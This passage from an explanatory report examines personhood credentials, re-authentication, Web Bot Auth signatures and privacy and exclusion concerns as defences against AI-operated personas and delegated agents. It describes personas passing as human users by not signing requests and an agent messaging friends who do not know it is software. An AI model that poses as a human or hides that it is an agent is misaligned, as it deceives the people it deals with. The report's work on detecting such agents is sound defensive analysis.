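The main proposed remedy is re-authentication, which means checking again that the credential is still held by the person who enrolled. *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) describes World's version, in which Zoom users can verify themselves with a phone camera and an app that compares the result with their encrypted Orb record. Zoom then displays a badge to show that they are human and are who they claim to be. The second claim goes beyond proof of personhood, because an iris scan alone doesn't reveal a name.

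Re-authentication works well against theft, because the thief's face won't match. It also makes an outright sale less useful, because the seller has to return for each check. A willing lender can still pass each check and return the account to the agent, but this takes human time. For 1,000 personas, one-minute checks take about 17 hours a month if done monthly and 500 hours, roughly three full-time jobs, if done daily. Frequent checks would therefore restore some of the human labour that agents removed.

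Frequent checks would also burden honest users. The US standard allows face comparison to wrongly reject up to 1% of genuine attempts. At that rate, a daily check would reject a real person three or four times a year. A site could reserve checks for important moments, such as a large payment or a first meeting arranged through a dating site.

An expiry date is simpler and reveals less, because the old credential stops working and the holder has to enrol again. Expiry also limits the damage from theft. Replacing a stolen credential before it expires is harder, because an issuer that replaces credentials too easily may let one person collect several.

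### Connecting an agent to a person

Delegation needs a different remedy because the credential holder has done nothing wrong by using an agent. Adler and colleagues suggest that an agent could prove to a site that it acts for someone with a personhood credential, without revealing that person's name. If the agent caused harm, the site could suspend the holder's right to use agents there. The site could also tell when several agents acted for the same holder, which would expose a buyer who uses five agents to make five low offers for the same item.

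Companies have started to build such links. Axios reports that Okta, which makes login software, and Vercel, which hosts websites, are working with World on tools to verify that a person approved certain actions by an AI system. In October 2026, World also outlined possible checks for agents acting on a person's behalf (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). World's new tools for banks combine liveness tests, credentials and agent verification (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026). These are early products, and Reid and colleagues still list agent identity standards among the gaps in agent governance.

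Requiring approval for a single action provides stronger evidence than a credential because somebody has to respond at that moment. This works for a $5,000 transfer but not for a year of conversation, since nobody would approve thousands of messages one by one, and people who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading.

Even when an agent is securely linked to its owner, other users may not know that they are talking to software. In the earlier example of the woman whose agent answers her friends, the site could verify that she had given permission, but her friends would still be deceived unless the site labelled the messages as AI-written.

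Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, lets an agent identify itself to a website. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key, and the agent signs its requests with the matching secret key. The website looks up the public key and checks the signature. A scraper without the secret key can't produce a valid signature, so it can't pose as, say, ChatGPT Agent. The signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not the customer the agent is working for, and it doesn't show whether that customer has permission to use the account.

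Web Bot Auth identifies only agents whose operators choose to sign their requests. An AI-operated persona poses as a person using a browser, and people's browsers don't send these signatures. If neither people nor personas sign, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A site must then rely on behaviour, such as mouse movement, to find undeclared agents.

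Adler and colleagues argue that agents with trustworthy owners benefit from proving that their owners are trustworthy, so over time people will become suspicious of agents that don't. This may well work in a market where everyone knows they are dealing with agents, but it fails on a site that also admits people without signed credentials, because a persona can pass as one of them.

A site could close that gap by requiring every visitor to present either an agent's signature or a personhood credential. An operator would then need to borrow a credential, which is harder than leaving out a signature. But every human visitor would also need a credential, which raises the strongest objections to the approach.

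### Privacy and exclusion

The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Orb's Eye* warns that a global iris system could help authoritarian governments track people, and that nobody can replace an iris after a leak. World replies that it keeps no readable central record, and Nusca's newsletter quotes its product chief: "everything is open source and auditable". Published code helps outsiders check the design, but they also need to know that each Orb runs that code. This matters because, according to the Bavarian decision, the stored codes were readable for almost ten months.

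A zero-knowledge proof partly addresses fears of surveillance because sites can't use the credential itself to track someone, though they can still recognise the person's browser or email address. A dishonest site could also claim a user's credential needs renewal and ask for a photograph of their passport. Adler and colleagues suggest that a standard renewal process would make fraudulent requests easier to recognise. They also caution that people may speak less freely if they believe a credential reveals their name, even if it doesn't.

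Exclusion is harder to solve with cryptography. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures Adler and colleagues cite, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. Iris scans don't require documents, but people must visit an Orb to be scanned. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics, whose posts would then look less credible than those of verified users.

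Under the US standard for official identity checks, companies should provide trusted referees, who are trained staff who can consider other evidence when someone fails the normal process. The standard's examples of people who may need one include homeless people, victims of identity theft and people with little credit history, such as the engineer from Lagos. An applicant can also bring someone to vouch for them, if the service allows it. That person has to pass a check at least as strict as the applicant's, and the company has to record the relationship, so it could notice if one person vouched for 50 strangers.

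Adler and colleagues recommend keeping credentials optional for basic services and offering several ways to get one. This excludes fewer people, but it also means a missing credential isn't strong evidence of a persona. In the dating site example, 40% of real members and 97% of personas have no credential, so a persona is only 2.4 times as likely as a real member to lack one.

Personhood credentials could also protect some people from false accusations. Adler and colleagues give the example of a man who lost his fluent speech and now makes phone calls with an AI version of his voice. Companies that screen out AI callers keep flagging him as a fraudster. A credential could help him if the companies accept it from callers whose voices their software has flagged.
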